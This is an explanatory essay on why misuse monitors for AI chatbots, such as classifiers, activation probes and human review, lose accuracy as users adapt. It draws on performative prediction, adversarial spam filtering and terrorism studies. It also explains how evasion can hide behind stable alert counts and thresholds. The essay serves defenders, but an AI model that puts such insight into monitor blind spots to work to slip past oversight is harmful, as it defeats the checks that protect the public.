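# How AI misuse monitors lose accuracy when adversaries adapt to them

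## What misuse monitors do and how they lose accuracy

A misuse monitor is a system that reads the traffic between users and an AI model and flags harmful requests, conversations or accounts. Companies that offer large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run monitors to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks, fraud, biological weapons and other forbidden uses. They also train the models to refuse such requests, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, says this training is not robust enough to rely on without a separate monitor.

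A monitor makes predictions about people, who can change their behavior in response. A user whose request is blocked or whose account is closed learns something about what the monitor detects, and may then try another method, pick another victim or move to another company's model. A monitor that caught nine in ten harmful users in its first month may catch fewer in its sixth, even if nobody has changed it. Companies need to know how fast this happens, what slows it and whether secrecy about the monitor helps, so they can judge how often they must rebuild their monitors and how long test scores from launch day stay reliable.

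### Kinds of monitor

Most monitors are classifiers, models that sort text into harmful and harmless. A classifier can run on the user's input, the model's output, or both. Developers can give an ordinary language model written instructions to judge a conversation, or they can train a model for the job on labelled examples. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, considers prompted classifiers quick to set up but expensive at volume, while trained ones take longer to develop but are then usually faster and cheaper to run. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes automated checks on prompts, answers and uploaded files. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that Anthropic, Claude's developer, runs several classifiers side by side, each looking for one type of harm. When one detects harm, the company can block the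 answer or add instructions that steer the model's response.

A probe is a very small classifier that instead works on a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent the text at each stage of the model's computation. In the simplest version that Kramár and colleagues test, the probe takes the activations for every token (a word or piece of a word) at one middle layer, multiplies them by learned weights, and averages the results into a single score. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The best probes for Gemini performed about as well as full language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the price. But each probe is specific to one model, so developers generally have to retrain it when they release a new version.

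Companies often use a cheap monitor to decide which cases to send to an expensive one. In the Gemini experiments, the probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to a language model. The pair made fewer errors than either did alone, though the error bars were wide. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a similar system, in which a probe screens all traffic and a stronger combination of probe and classifier checks whatever the first probe flags. This system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with 23.7% for the company's earlier classifiers.

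Some misuse shows up only across many conversations. To find it, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for account-level patterns, such as an automated influence operation. Human investigators take the most serious leads. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, they collect leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources, then work out what the person was doing and, where the evidence allows, who it was. They then ban the accounts and pass the findings to the people who maintain the classifiers. The Frontier Model Forum thinks human reviewers may be harder to exploit than automated monitors in the near term, but they are slow and scarce. Delay matters because some harm is irreversible, and Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that nobody can recall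 stolen data.

### Thresholds, error rates and rare misuse

A monitor usually gives each case a score and flags those that score above a threshold that the operator chooses. Lowering the threshold raises both the true-positive rate, which is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

The threshold depends on how many false alarms the operator can handle. Pramod and colleagues tie it to the capacity for human review, and compare monitors by the share of harmful cases they catch at a capped false-positive rate. The threshold also depends on how severe the harm could be. For Claude Fable 5, a model with strong skills in hacking and biology, Anthropic deliberately blocked many requests that were probably innocent. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this range of blocked requests a "safety margin"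 and says it is much larger than at any earlier launch.

Moving a threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. Reducing false alarms without missing more harmful cases takes a better classifier. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules its biology classifier learns from and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the retrained classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model and still generally fired on dangerous material.

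The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful. It is very low in real traffic, which is easy to forget when reading test results because researchers fill their test sets with harmful examples. If a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 are malicious, a monitor with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 90 malicious users and 9,999 others. If the malicious users then learn what the monitor detects and the true-positive rate halves, it flags only 45 of them and still flags the 9,999 others.

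| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 90% | 45% |
| Malicious users flagged | 90 | 45 |
| Malicious users missed | 10 | 55 |
| Harmless users flagged | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Total alerts | 10,089 | 10,044 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 0.89% | 0.45% |

The number of malicious users who get through has risen more than fivefold, but the number of alerts has fallen by only 0.4%. Nobody watching the alert count would notice the change. If false alerts occur independently across users, chance alone would move the total by about 100 in either direction, more than twice the fall.

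A lower false-positive rate makes the loss of detections easier to see. Anthropic reports that its newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of use. If the same rate applied to users instead of queries, the service in the example would have about 500 false alerts, and losing 45 detections would reduce total alerts from 590 to 545, or nearly 8%. At the 10% false-positive ceiling that Pramod and colleagues use in their tests, the service would have almost 100,000 false alerts, which would obscure the same loss.

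Reviewers who checked every alert by hand would see the number of confirmed malicious users fall from 90 to 45, but they could not tell why. Half of the malicious users may have learned to avoid detection, or half may have given up and left. The confirmed alerts look the same either way, but the monitor has got worse only if users have learned to avoid it.

Published enforcement figures have the same weakness. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, and the company's next half-yearly update gave a figure of 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. The eightfold rise could come from more misuse, more fake accounts, better detection or a stricter threshold. In the first half of 2026, the company also received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, which provide limited evidence about false positives. None of these figures include the people the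 monitors missed. Estimating a true-positive rate requires cases already known to be harmful, which researchers can either stage or find later through another route.

### Ordinary drift and adversarial decay

Decay here means that a fixed monitor catches a smaller share of harmful cases over time, at an unchanged false-positive rate. This can happen without an adversary. Machine-learning researchers use "drift" for any change over time in the data a model receives, whatever the cause. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on very long ones, which a programmer might send innocently by pasting in an entire codebase. An update to the underlying model can also leave a probe out of date, which *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) treats as a separate problem.

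A reflexive adversary is someone who changes behaviour because of what they believe a monitor detects. Most papers instead say "adaptive adversary" or "strategic adversary". The second term is associated with strategic classification, a research field that *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) describes as the study of people who manipulate their own features to get a favourable prediction. In the standard example, which Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) describe in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, loan applicants change their payment patterns because a bank's credit model rewards it, and the patterns no longer predict who will repay. The advantage of "reflexive" is that it conveys that the prediction alters the thing it predicts. This can happen without ill will. In an example from *Performative Prediction*, by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), drivers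 crowd onto a road because a traffic service said it was clear.

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, describe three features that distinguish adversarial drift from ordinary drift. First, only the malicious cases change. Second, the change depends on which classifier the defender has deployed, because the adversary studies that classifier first. Third, the change always works against the classifier, because the adversary gains nothing unless detection gets worse.

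These traits explain why the usual drift alarms do poorly. Many watch for a shift in the overall distribution of the data. In the worked example, only 45 of a million users have changed their behavior, and they did so to look like everyone else. Sethi and Kantardzic add that conventional methods assume the change is benign and that updating the classifier will fix it, but an adversary can study the updated classifier too.

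Real systems face both kinds of change at once. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) notes that in spam and malware detection, new campaigns shift the data on their own, and deliberate evasion adds to the shift. A falling detection rate is therefore weak evidence of evasion until someone has ruled out more ordinary explanations.

Controlled tests get around this by fixing the adversary's behaviour in advance. They can use a static attacker, who ignores the monitor, or an adaptive attacker, who uses knowledge of the monitor to choose an attack. The Gemini tests approximated both, with a stock of existing jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and an automated search for new ones. The gap between the two detection rates shows how far a monitor's detection rate could fall when attackers adapt. It does not show how long that would take,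 because a researcher may give the adaptive attacker in an afternoon knowledge that real users would need months to acquire.

### Substitution, diffusion of benefits and adaptation

For decades, criminologists have studied how offenders respond to obstacles, and their vocabulary fits monitors fairly well. Substitution, which they call displacement, is a switch to something else after one option becomes harder. If a shop puts security tags on its razors, a thief may turn to false refund claims (another tactic), steal batteries (another target) or walk to the shop across the road (another provider). *Defining Displacement*, a guide for police analysts from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, lists changes of time, place, target, tactic and type of offence. Provider is not on that list, but it matters for AI because a banned user can open an account with a competitor or download a model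 that no company monitors. The ban then looks successful to the first company because the misuse has left its service.

Substitution is less common than people expect. Clarke and Weisburd's *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* cites research showing that opportunistic motorcycle thefts fell when Germany began to enforce helmet laws, and that thefts of cars and bicycles did not rise much in response. A 2008 review, summarised by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, found displacement in 26% of the instances where evaluators had looked for it. However, even complete displacement could escape notice. If some burglars turn to robbery, others to cheque fraud and others to drug dealing, each change is too small to distinguish from the normal variation in crime figures.

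The same review found the opposite effect, diffusion of benefits, about as often, in 27% of instances. This is a fall in attacks on targets that a measure did not directly protect. Clarke and Weisburd's best example is a fleet of 80 buses in the north of England. The operator put working cameras on two buses and dummy cameras on three, and vandalism dropped sharply across all 80. The children responsible knew that cameras existed and had heard about vandals getting caught, but could not tell which buses had them. A misuse monitor might have a similar effect if a few well-known bans deterred people from making requests that it would have missed. The operator advertised the cameras but left people unsure how many buses had them, which also suggests a use for concealment, meaning keeping secret what a monitor looks for, how it works or when it has fired.

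Adaptation is slower, and happens when people, often different ones, later discover a weakness in a measure that had worked. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Expect offenders to react* uses British credit card fraud as an example. In the mid-1990s, police, government and card issuers tightened the checks on purchases and the delivery of new cards, and fraud losses fell markedly. Years later, losses rose again, mainly through internet sales, where no one sees the card, and counterfeiting by organised gangs. An evaluation that stopped after two good years would have missed the reversal. Some measures do last, however. Safecracking was once common, but better technology has made it very rare.

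### Why terrorism research is relevant

Most of this evidence concerns vandals, thieves and fraudsters, many of whom will give up if the reward no longer justifies the trouble. The people an AI company most wants to stop may be more persistent. Terrorist groups are a closer match, since many pursue the same aim for years after a particular method fails. The countermeasures they face are often visible, and dated records of their attacks span decades, so researchers can count incidents before and after a known change, such as the start of universal passenger screening at US airports in 1973. The comparison is imperfect because a passenger can see a metal detector, while a chatbot user may never learn that a monitor exists.

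Other sources provide different kinds of evidence. Theoretical models show when retraining can keep pace with people who respond to it. Histories of armed groups show how long countermeasures lasted before they failed. Malware, spam and fraud detectors have faced profit-seeking adversaries for many years, and their error rates are on record. Controlled tests measure AI monitors directly against static and adaptive attackers. The reports that AI companies publish after blocking misuse come closest to the real setting, although a company can describe only the adversaries it caught.

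## Theoretical models of adversaries who respond to detection

Economists and computer scientists have mostly modelled adversaries who respond to detection as choosing the available action with the largest net gain. In the economic models, the adversary can change the kind of attack, while in the computer-science models, the adversary can change the features of the attack that a classifier measures. Depending on the model, misuse moves to something the monitor does not cover, detection keeps rising and falling, or detection settles at a steady level.

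### Choosing a different attack

*An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* (Landes, 1978) assumes that a potential hijacker chooses between hijacking and lawful activity by comparing their expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In late 1971, a man using the alias "D. B. Cooper" parachuted from a US airliner with $200,000 in ransom and escaped. Seventeen copycat attempts followed, and all failed. The eleven people who went to prison received sentences averaging 43 years. The attempts had stopped by the end of 1972, which Landes attributes to the low expected return.

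Enders and Sandler (2001), in *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99*, apply this reasoning to a group that divides a limited budget between terrorism and legal activities such as propaganda. If an attack succeeds with probability π, the group's expected utility is

E(U) = π × U(W_S) + (1 − π) × U(W_F)

Here W_S is the group's wealth after a success and W_F is its wealth after a failure, both measured in money. Both include income from legal activity. A success adds the gain from the attack, and a failure subtracts a penalty, such as wasted resources or imprisoned members. The function U converts wealth into satisfaction.

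The group also has to divide its terrorism budget among types of attack. In a model that goes back to a 1983 paper by Sandler, Tschirhart and Cauley, it does so until the last dollar spent on each type brings the same expected gain:

MG₁/p₁ = MG₂/p₂ = MG₃/p₃

MG is the expected gain from one more attack of a given type, and p is the cost of that attack. If the ratio MG/p differed between types, the group could do better by moving a dollar from the type with the lowest ratio to the type with the highest. A countermeasure that raises p₁ lowers the first ratio, so the group moves money to other types of attack until the ratios are equal again.

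Suppose a fraud gang has a budget of 100 and two schemes. Each attempt costs 1, and n attempts at either scheme bring in 10√n. The gang spends 50 on each scheme and earns 141. A monitor then raises the cost of each attempt at the first scheme to 4. The gang now earns the most by spending 20 on the first scheme and 80 on the second. Attempts at the first scheme fall from 50 to 5, so the company running the monitor sees a 90% drop in misuse, but the gang's earnings fall by only 21%, to 112.

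The amount of substitution depends on how quickly returns diminish. If earnings grew with the logarithm of n instead of its square root, the gang would still spend 50 on each scheme, and attempts at the second would not rise. If returns diminished even faster, attempts at the second would fall because the gang would spend more on the first. The model is therefore consistent with the criminological finding that displacement is common but far from universal. It cannot predict the amount of displacement without data on the adversary's returns.

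In a simpler version, the adversary picks one option. Suppose three options have net values of 7, 4 and 3, and a countermeasure lowers the value of any option it covers by 5.

| Options covered | Value of first | Value of second | Value of third | Adversary picks | Adversary's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 4 | 3 | First | 0 |
| First | 2 | 4 | 3 | Second | 3 |
| First and second | 2 | −1 | 3 | Third | 4 |
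| All three | 2 | −1 | −2 | First | 5 |

Covering only the first option lowers the adversary's payoff by 3 rather than 5, because the adversary can switch to the second option, which is still worth 4. The payoff falls by the full 5 only if the countermeasure covers every option. Enders and Sandler therefore advise governments to make all types of attack harder or to cut the terrorist group's resources. An AI company can cover every kind of misuse on its own service but not on a competitor's.

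*Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) describes a related problem among governments. Each country gains by deflecting a terrorist network toward its neighbours, so countries can end up in a "deterrence race" in which they all overspend. AI companies that judge their monitors only by misuse on their own services have a similar incentive to push misuse elsewhere.

How much a defense hurts the adversary is also a poor measure of how much it helps the public, because the adversary's second choice of attack may do more harm than the first. According to Enders and Sandler, better security at US embassies reduced attacks on the buildings, which usually injured nobody, but increased assassinations of staff outside them.

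The assumption that adversaries are rational is less of a weakness than it looks. Landes reports that courts sent 15 of 60 captured hijackers to mental institutions when many hijackers escaped, and 2 of 12 once all of them were caught. The mentally ill therefore seem to have been deterred about as much as everyone else, although the numbers are small. A more serious weakness is that the models give adversaries a fixed list of options. Sandler warns that barriers lead terrorists to invent ways around them, and that news coverage then spreads each invention to other groups. Such an invention would add an unforeseen fourth option to the table.

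### Disguising the same attack

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, consider an adversary who keeps the same aim and alters the evidence. Their example is a spammer facing an email filter. The spammer can change a message x into another message x′, and each change has a cost, perhaps because the altered advertisement sells less. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that would get the message through, and makes them only if

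W(x, x′) < ΔU

where W is the total cost of the changes and ΔU is how much more a delivered message is worth to the spammer than a blocked one.

The company then assumes the spammer has done this and designs a new filter. When a message looks innocent, the new filter also takes into account all the spam that a spammer would have found worth turning into that message, and blocks the message if there is enough of it.

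Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam emails from a linguistics mailing list. In their model, the spammer gained 20 points for each spam message delivered and lost 1 point for each change. The ordinary filter was naive Bayes, a classifier that adds up the evidence from each word separately.

| Filter and spam | Spam missed, of 481 | Legitimate emails blocked, of 2,412 |
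|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, unaltered spam | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, altered spam | 481 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware filter, altered spam | 93 | 0 |

Altered messages cut the ordinary filter's detection rate from 80% to zero, and the adversary-aware filter restored it completely. False alarms fell, because a rational spammer would have disguised any obvious spam, so a message that still looked like spam was more likely to be innocent. The recovery was weaker when the test allowed a different, narrower set of changes: the ordinary filter missed 408 altered messages and the adversary-aware filter missed 164.

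These results depend on each side knowing everything the other stands to gain or lose, which the researchers call unlikely in practice. The company knew exactly how far the spammer would go. The spammer was still attacking the old filter, so the company made the last move.

When the researchers let the game continue, it never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. In each round the spammer used the current filter's decisions to learn a new approximation of it, and the company then retrained the filter. Features that the spammer had copied from innocent mail became signs of spam after retraining, so the spammer dropped them. The next retraining removed that association, and the features became useful to the spammer again. A company that kept older examples in its training data might avoid this cycle. If a monitor's performance does cycle this way, a single test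 could measure either the high level or the low one.

### Moving the threshold

The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school. If a school used that fact to select pupils, parents could simply buy books. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, use this example to introduce a game in which an institution publishes a rule and people then respond to it. Acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, so moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2. A person with features x will change them to x′ when x′ would be accepted and

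c(x, x′) < 2

where c(x, x′) is the cost of the change. The institution wants its decisions to match what people were originally like, before they changed anything.

Unlike in the spam game, honest people can respond too. Imagine that 1,000 people apply to use an AI model with fewer restrictions on security work. The company gives each applicant a trust score from 0 to 9, and 100 applicants get each score. Those who score 5 or more are honest and the rest are malicious. Raising a score by one point takes one unit of effort, such as time spent building a convincing account history, and access is worth two units of effort to everyone.

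| Threshold for access | Malicious admitted | Honest refused | Honest who pay to get in | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, before anyone knows the rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 5, once everyone knows it | 100 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 7 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 90% |

Once people know the threshold is 5, malicious applicants with a score of 4 gain a point at a cost of 1 and get in. Raising the threshold to 6 stops them, because gaining two points would cost as much as access is worth. The 100 honest applicants who score 5 now fall short too, but they need only one more point, so they get it. Accuracy returns to 100%, though these honest applicants now have to raise their scores to get in. At a threshold of 7, they would need two points and would give up. For a monitor that flags suspicion scores above a threshold, the equivalent move is to lower the threshold, which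 is roughly what Anthropic did with the "safety margin" around Claude Fable 5.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) proves that this trade-off holds for a broad class of cost functions. It defines the social burden as the average cost that a deserving person must pay to be accepted. Any threshold that does better against strategic applicants than the original one also increases this burden. The burden can also fall unevenly. If some honest applicants in the example had to pay 2 per point, perhaps because they had no employer to vouch for them, those with a score of 5 would be shut out at a threshold of 6.

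Finding the best rule is easy in some cases and very hard in others. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for "separable" costs, where the cost of moving between two states is the difference between the values assigned to them. On 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam, their classifier beat a standard one even with little gaming and wrong estimates of the spammers' costs. For general costs, they prove that even closely approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no fast method can always find even a local optimum, a rule that no small adjustment would improve, unless a whole class of local-search problems can be solved quickly.

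For a misuse monitor, the model's weakest assumption is that everyone values acceptance equally. Suppose that access is worth 6 to malicious applicants and still 2 to honest ones. At a threshold of 5, all 500 malicious applicants get in. A threshold of 10 keeps them all out but also rejects 400 of the 500 honest applicants. Every threshold between 6 and 10 produces 400 mistakes, and only the split between admitted malicious applicants and rejected honest ones changes. Changing the threshold works when malicious users give up at about the same point as honest ones, but the most dangerous users are the least likely to give up that early. The model also assumes that everyone knows the rule, which is false when a company keeps its monitor secret.

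### Retraining on data that the monitor has changed

Most companies would respond to falling detection by retraining the monitor on recent data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), a group that included Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, worked out when this succeeds in the paper that introduced performative prediction. They do not model the adversary's costs at all. They write θ for the monitor's settings, D(θ) for the data that appear once the company deploys those settings, and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss, or penalty for error, on a case z. Retraining fits each version to the data that the previous version produced:

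θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θₜ)

A stable point is a setting that retraining leaves unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

The three symbols have the following meanings:

- ε is the sensitivity of people's behaviour to the monitor. If the company changes θ by one unit, the data move by at most ε units, measured by how far one would have to shift the old cases, on average, to turn them into the new ones.
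- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when either the settings or the data change.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, meaning its minimum curvature. A larger γ means that the loss rises more steeply away from the best settings, so the data pin those settings down more firmly.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the distance keeps shrinking if εβ/γ is below 1.

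As an example, let θ be a monitor's estimate of how many requests a malicious account makes per day. Malicious users know the estimate and shift their request rate away from it, and the company then retrains the monitor on their new behavior. If the loss is half the squared error, β and γ both equal 1, so retraining converges when ε is below 1. All three responses in the table have a stable point at 20, and the company starts with an estimate of 24.

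| Retraining round | Users make 30 − 0.5θ requests (ε = 0.5) | Users make 40 − θ requests (ε = 1) | Users make 50 − 1.5θ requests (ε = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 1 | 18 | 16 | 14 |
| 2 | 21 | 24 | 29 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 16 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 20.25 | 24 | 40.25 |

With a mild response, the estimate converges to 20. With a stronger response it cycles forever, and with the strongest the error grows with each retraining. Some problems have no stable point. Perdomo and colleagues give an example that amounts to forecasting whether someone will attack, when that person attacks only if the forecast is below one half. Retraining then makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely.

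Retraining can settle on stable settings that are worse than others the company could have chosen, because each round fits the latest data without accounting for how the new version will change them. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable and best settings are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data, so the two are close when people respond weakly. When ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, however, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the only stable point is the worst setting available, and retraining converges to it. A company in that position would see its numbers settle and might conclude that the monitor was working.

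The convergence theorem covers only some monitors. Kehrenberg and colleagues stress that the guarantee requires all three conditions. A simple probe can meet the conditions on the loss, because developers can train it with a strongly convex loss. A language model trained as a classifier does not meet them, although retraining may still work for it in practice. The basic theorem also assumes unlimited data. With finite samples, the guarantee requires ε to be below γ/(2β), and the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Confirmed cases of misuse are rare, so few companies could collect enough examples.

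The theory's assumption that D(θ) never changes is the one that fits adversaries worst. It implies that if a company deployed the same monitor in January and again in December, users would behave identically both times, even though real users would have had eleven months to learn.

### Adversaries who learn over time

Recent extensions mostly improve how the company learns. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a result by Farina and Perdomo that removes the limit on ε. The company updates its model with a "no-regret" method, whose average loss ends up close to that of the best single model in hindsight. If it then picks at random among all the versions it has deployed, that mixture is approximately stable, however people respond to each version. In the forecasting example, a method that took ever smaller steps would hover just above and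 below one half instead of jumping between 0 and 1. But people are still assumed to respond to any given model in the same way each time.

The repeated spam game comes closer to modelling an adversary who learns, since the spammer studies each new filter, but the spammer's options and the effort they take stay the same. Real adversaries would probably find evasion easier as they practise it or share what they know. Suppose that the malicious applicants in the trust-score example learn to raise their scores with half the effort, while honest applicants need as much effort as before. The threshold of 6, which had produced no errors, now admits 200 malicious applicants. Raising it to 8 keeps them out but also refuses 200 honest applicants.

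## Statistical studies of terrorist attacks after new security measures

A group that can no longer hijack aircraft may take hostages elsewhere or stop taking hostages. Rational-choice models allow for either, so researchers have turned to records of attacks before and after governments introduced new security measures. Much of this work concerns the metal detectors that US airports introduced in January 1973 and the fortification of US embassies in October 1976. Economists who studied these records generally concluded that terrorists switch to other kinds of attack, but criminologists have found much less switching, sometimes when studying the same events.

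### Separating a policy from a trend

Raw counts of attacks are a poor guide to whether a security measure worked, because the result depends on which years are compared. In the US State Department figures that Sandler reproduces, transnational terrorist attacks, meaning those that involve more than one country, fell 38%, from 558 in 1972 to 345 in 1973, the first year of metal detectors. But 1972 was an unusually violent year. Attacks averaged 290 a year from 1968 to 1972 and 399 a year over the next five years, a rise of 38%.

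Interrupted time series analysis, which economists also call intervention analysis, estimates how far the count moved from the path it was already following. In its simplest form the model is

yₜ = a + b·yₜ₋₁ + c·Mₜ + error

Here yₜ is the number of attacks in quarter t and yₜ₋₁ is the number in the previous quarter. Mₜ is 0 before the policy starts and 1 afterwards. The coefficient b measures how much of a high or low quarter carries over into the next, and c measures the immediate effect of the policy. Because of the carry-over, the effect builds up over time to c/(1 − b).

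Enders and Sandler fitted an equation of this kind, with extra terms for other events, to attacks that killed at least one person between 1970 and mid-1996. They estimated b at 0.406 and c, for metal detectors, at 5.62. By these estimates, fatal attacks were 5.6 above their old level in the first quarter, 7.9 above it in the second and 8.8 in the third, and settled at about 9.5 above it.

A single equation cannot show terrorists exchanging one kind of attack for another. A vector autoregression has one equation for each kind, and every equation includes the recent counts of all of them. For hijackings (h) and kidnappings (k) it would be

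hₜ = a₁ + b₁·hₜ₋₁ + d₁·kₜ₋₁ + c₁·Mₜ + error

kₜ = a₂ + b₂·kₜ₋₁ + d₂·hₜ₋₁ + c₂·Mₜ + error

If c₁ is negative and c₂ is positive, hijackings fell and kidnappings rose when the policy began, which economists interpret as substitution. Much of the later dispute arises because the equations contain no information about who carried out each attack.

### Metal detectors, embassies and the Libya raid

*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) evaluated six policies using quarterly data from 1968 to 1988. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but assassinations, kidnappings and barricade missions (in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside) rose.

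Sandler reports that the main effects of airport security were 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, almost 12 more hostage incidents away from aircraft, and 7 more assassinations. Together these come to about 5 more attacks per quarter, not counting threats, which also fell. Hijackings worldwide had averaged just over 16 per quarter before 1973, so airport security seems to have prevented most of them without reducing the total number of serious attacks.

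Other work also suggests that security measures reduced hijackings. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) describes a forecast by Landes based on the pattern of hijackings up to 1972. Landes estimated that without mandatory screening, and with the chance of capture unchanged from 1972, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings between 1973 and 1976 than the 11 that took place. If that is right, the measures prevented roughly four in five of the hijackings that would otherwise have occurred.

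The rise in other attacks is less certain. When Enders and Sandler added data up to the end of 1999, the estimated effect of metal detectors on fatal attacks shrank from 5.62 to 4.71 attacks per quarter and was no longer significant at the 5% level. It became barely significant again when they dropped two other policies from the equation. They also tried a model with no policies, which assumes only that terrorism alternates between a calm state, with around 13 fatal attacks per quarter, and a violent one, with around 22. This model fitted the data slightly better than those that included metal detectors.

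Enders and Sandler acknowledge that such estimates can mislead. Researchers may pick the date of a supposed change after seeing the data, and other events near that date may have caused it. An effect may also fade even though it is modeled as permanent. They still trust the result for hijackings themselves, because that drop was so large and lasted so long.

The evidence on embassies is similar. According to Sandler, attacks on US diplomatic targets fell from about eight per quarter to just over three after the 1976 fortification. Enders and Sandler's 1993 study, which found the rise in assassinations mentioned earlier, also found that barricade missions fell in the long run. *Assessing the impact of terrorist‐thwarting policies* (Enders, Sandler and Cauley, 1990) found that diplomats from other countries also faced a somewhat greater risk. However, the later analysis of fatal attacks found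 no significant change in their total after 1976, and about six fewer per quarter after further fortification in 1985. Embassy security may therefore have changed who was killed without increasing the number of fatal attacks.

Attackers could also respond with deadlier attacks on the same targets. Henda Hsu and David McDowall looked for this in attacks on aviation and US diplomatic targets between 1970 and 2001. They found that attacks on the protected targets did not become deadlier, according to the University at Albany's *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?* (2017).

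Punishment and retaliation achieved less than physical barriers. The 1993 study found that two tough US laws passed in 1984 and the US raid on Libya in April 1986 had no lasting effect on attacks against US interests. Sandler reports that terrorism against the United States and the United Kingdom rose just after the raid, then returned to its old level within months. He thinks groups brought forward attacks they had planned for later. A lull would follow while they replaced the resources they had used, and an observer could easily credit the raid for it. Sandler also cites research on Israeli raids, after which terrorism fell, then returned to its old average within three quarters.

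### Pooling the estimates

Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism for *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*. They found seven evaluations outside medical research that were at least moderately rigorous, five of which covered airport security. Most of these counted attacks by quarter.

| Findings pooled | Average change per period | 95% confidence interval |
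|---|---|---|
| Airport security, hijackings | −6.25 | −8.79 to −3.14 |
| Airport security, other attacks | +6.75 | +3.68 to +9.82 |
| Airport security, all findings | −0.96 | −2.91 to +1.00 |
| Embassy and diplomatic protection, all findings | −0.45 | −2.17 to +1.27 |
| Libya raid, short run | +15.33 | +3.46 to +27.20 |

The common claim that metal detectors had no significant net effect on terrorism comes from the third row, which averages findings rather than adding up attacks. If a study reported 6 fewer hijackings, 4 more kidnappings and 4 more assassinations, the average finding would be an increase of 0.67, while the number of attacks would have risen by 2. The total can rise or fall even when the average is near zero.

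The embassy figure has the same problem, because it combines attacks on diplomats with hijackings and other incidents elsewhere. Lum and colleagues conclude from it that fortification does not appear to reduce attacks on the protected targets, but a combined figure cannot support that conclusion.

They warn that the pooled figures are only illustrative, since the studies cover different time periods and many of the findings overlap. The five studies of airport security are also closely related. Four use versions of the same chronology of terrorist incidents, and Enders, Sandler or Cauley co-wrote each one. Only one of the five has data from after 1988. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that evaluates crime-prevention practices, rates airport security as "promising" against hijacking but cautions that the results may not apply to today's airports.

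### Who stopped hijacking

Dugan and colleagues separated hijackers by motive and modelled the number of days from each hijacking attempt to the next, using 826 attempts up to 1985. In their model, a coefficient β multiplies the hazard, the rate at which new attempts arrive, by e^β. The coefficient for the measures of early 1973 was −0.949, which multiplies the rate by 0.39, a 61% reduction.

| Hijackings | Attempts | Change in rate after early 1973 | 95% confidence interval |
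|---|---|---|---|
| All | 826 | −61% | −72% to −46% |
| From US airports | 265 | −80% | −90% to −58% |
| From other countries | 556 | −48% | −65% to −22% |
| Diverted to Cuba | 272 | −62% | −84% to −11% |
| Non-terrorist | 700 | −63% | −74% to −47% |
| Terrorist | 123 | −47% | −76% to +17% |

Dugan and colleagues conclude that the policies reduced non-terrorist hijackings and had no impact on terrorist ones, but the table supports a weaker claim. The best estimate for terrorist hijackings is still a fall of nearly half, and there are too few cases to tell whether it is real. The difference between the two groups was well within what chance would produce (z = 0.78, where 1.96 is the usual threshold), and the researchers describe this support for their hypothesis as weak. The study therefore does not prove that committed adversaries ignore security measures.

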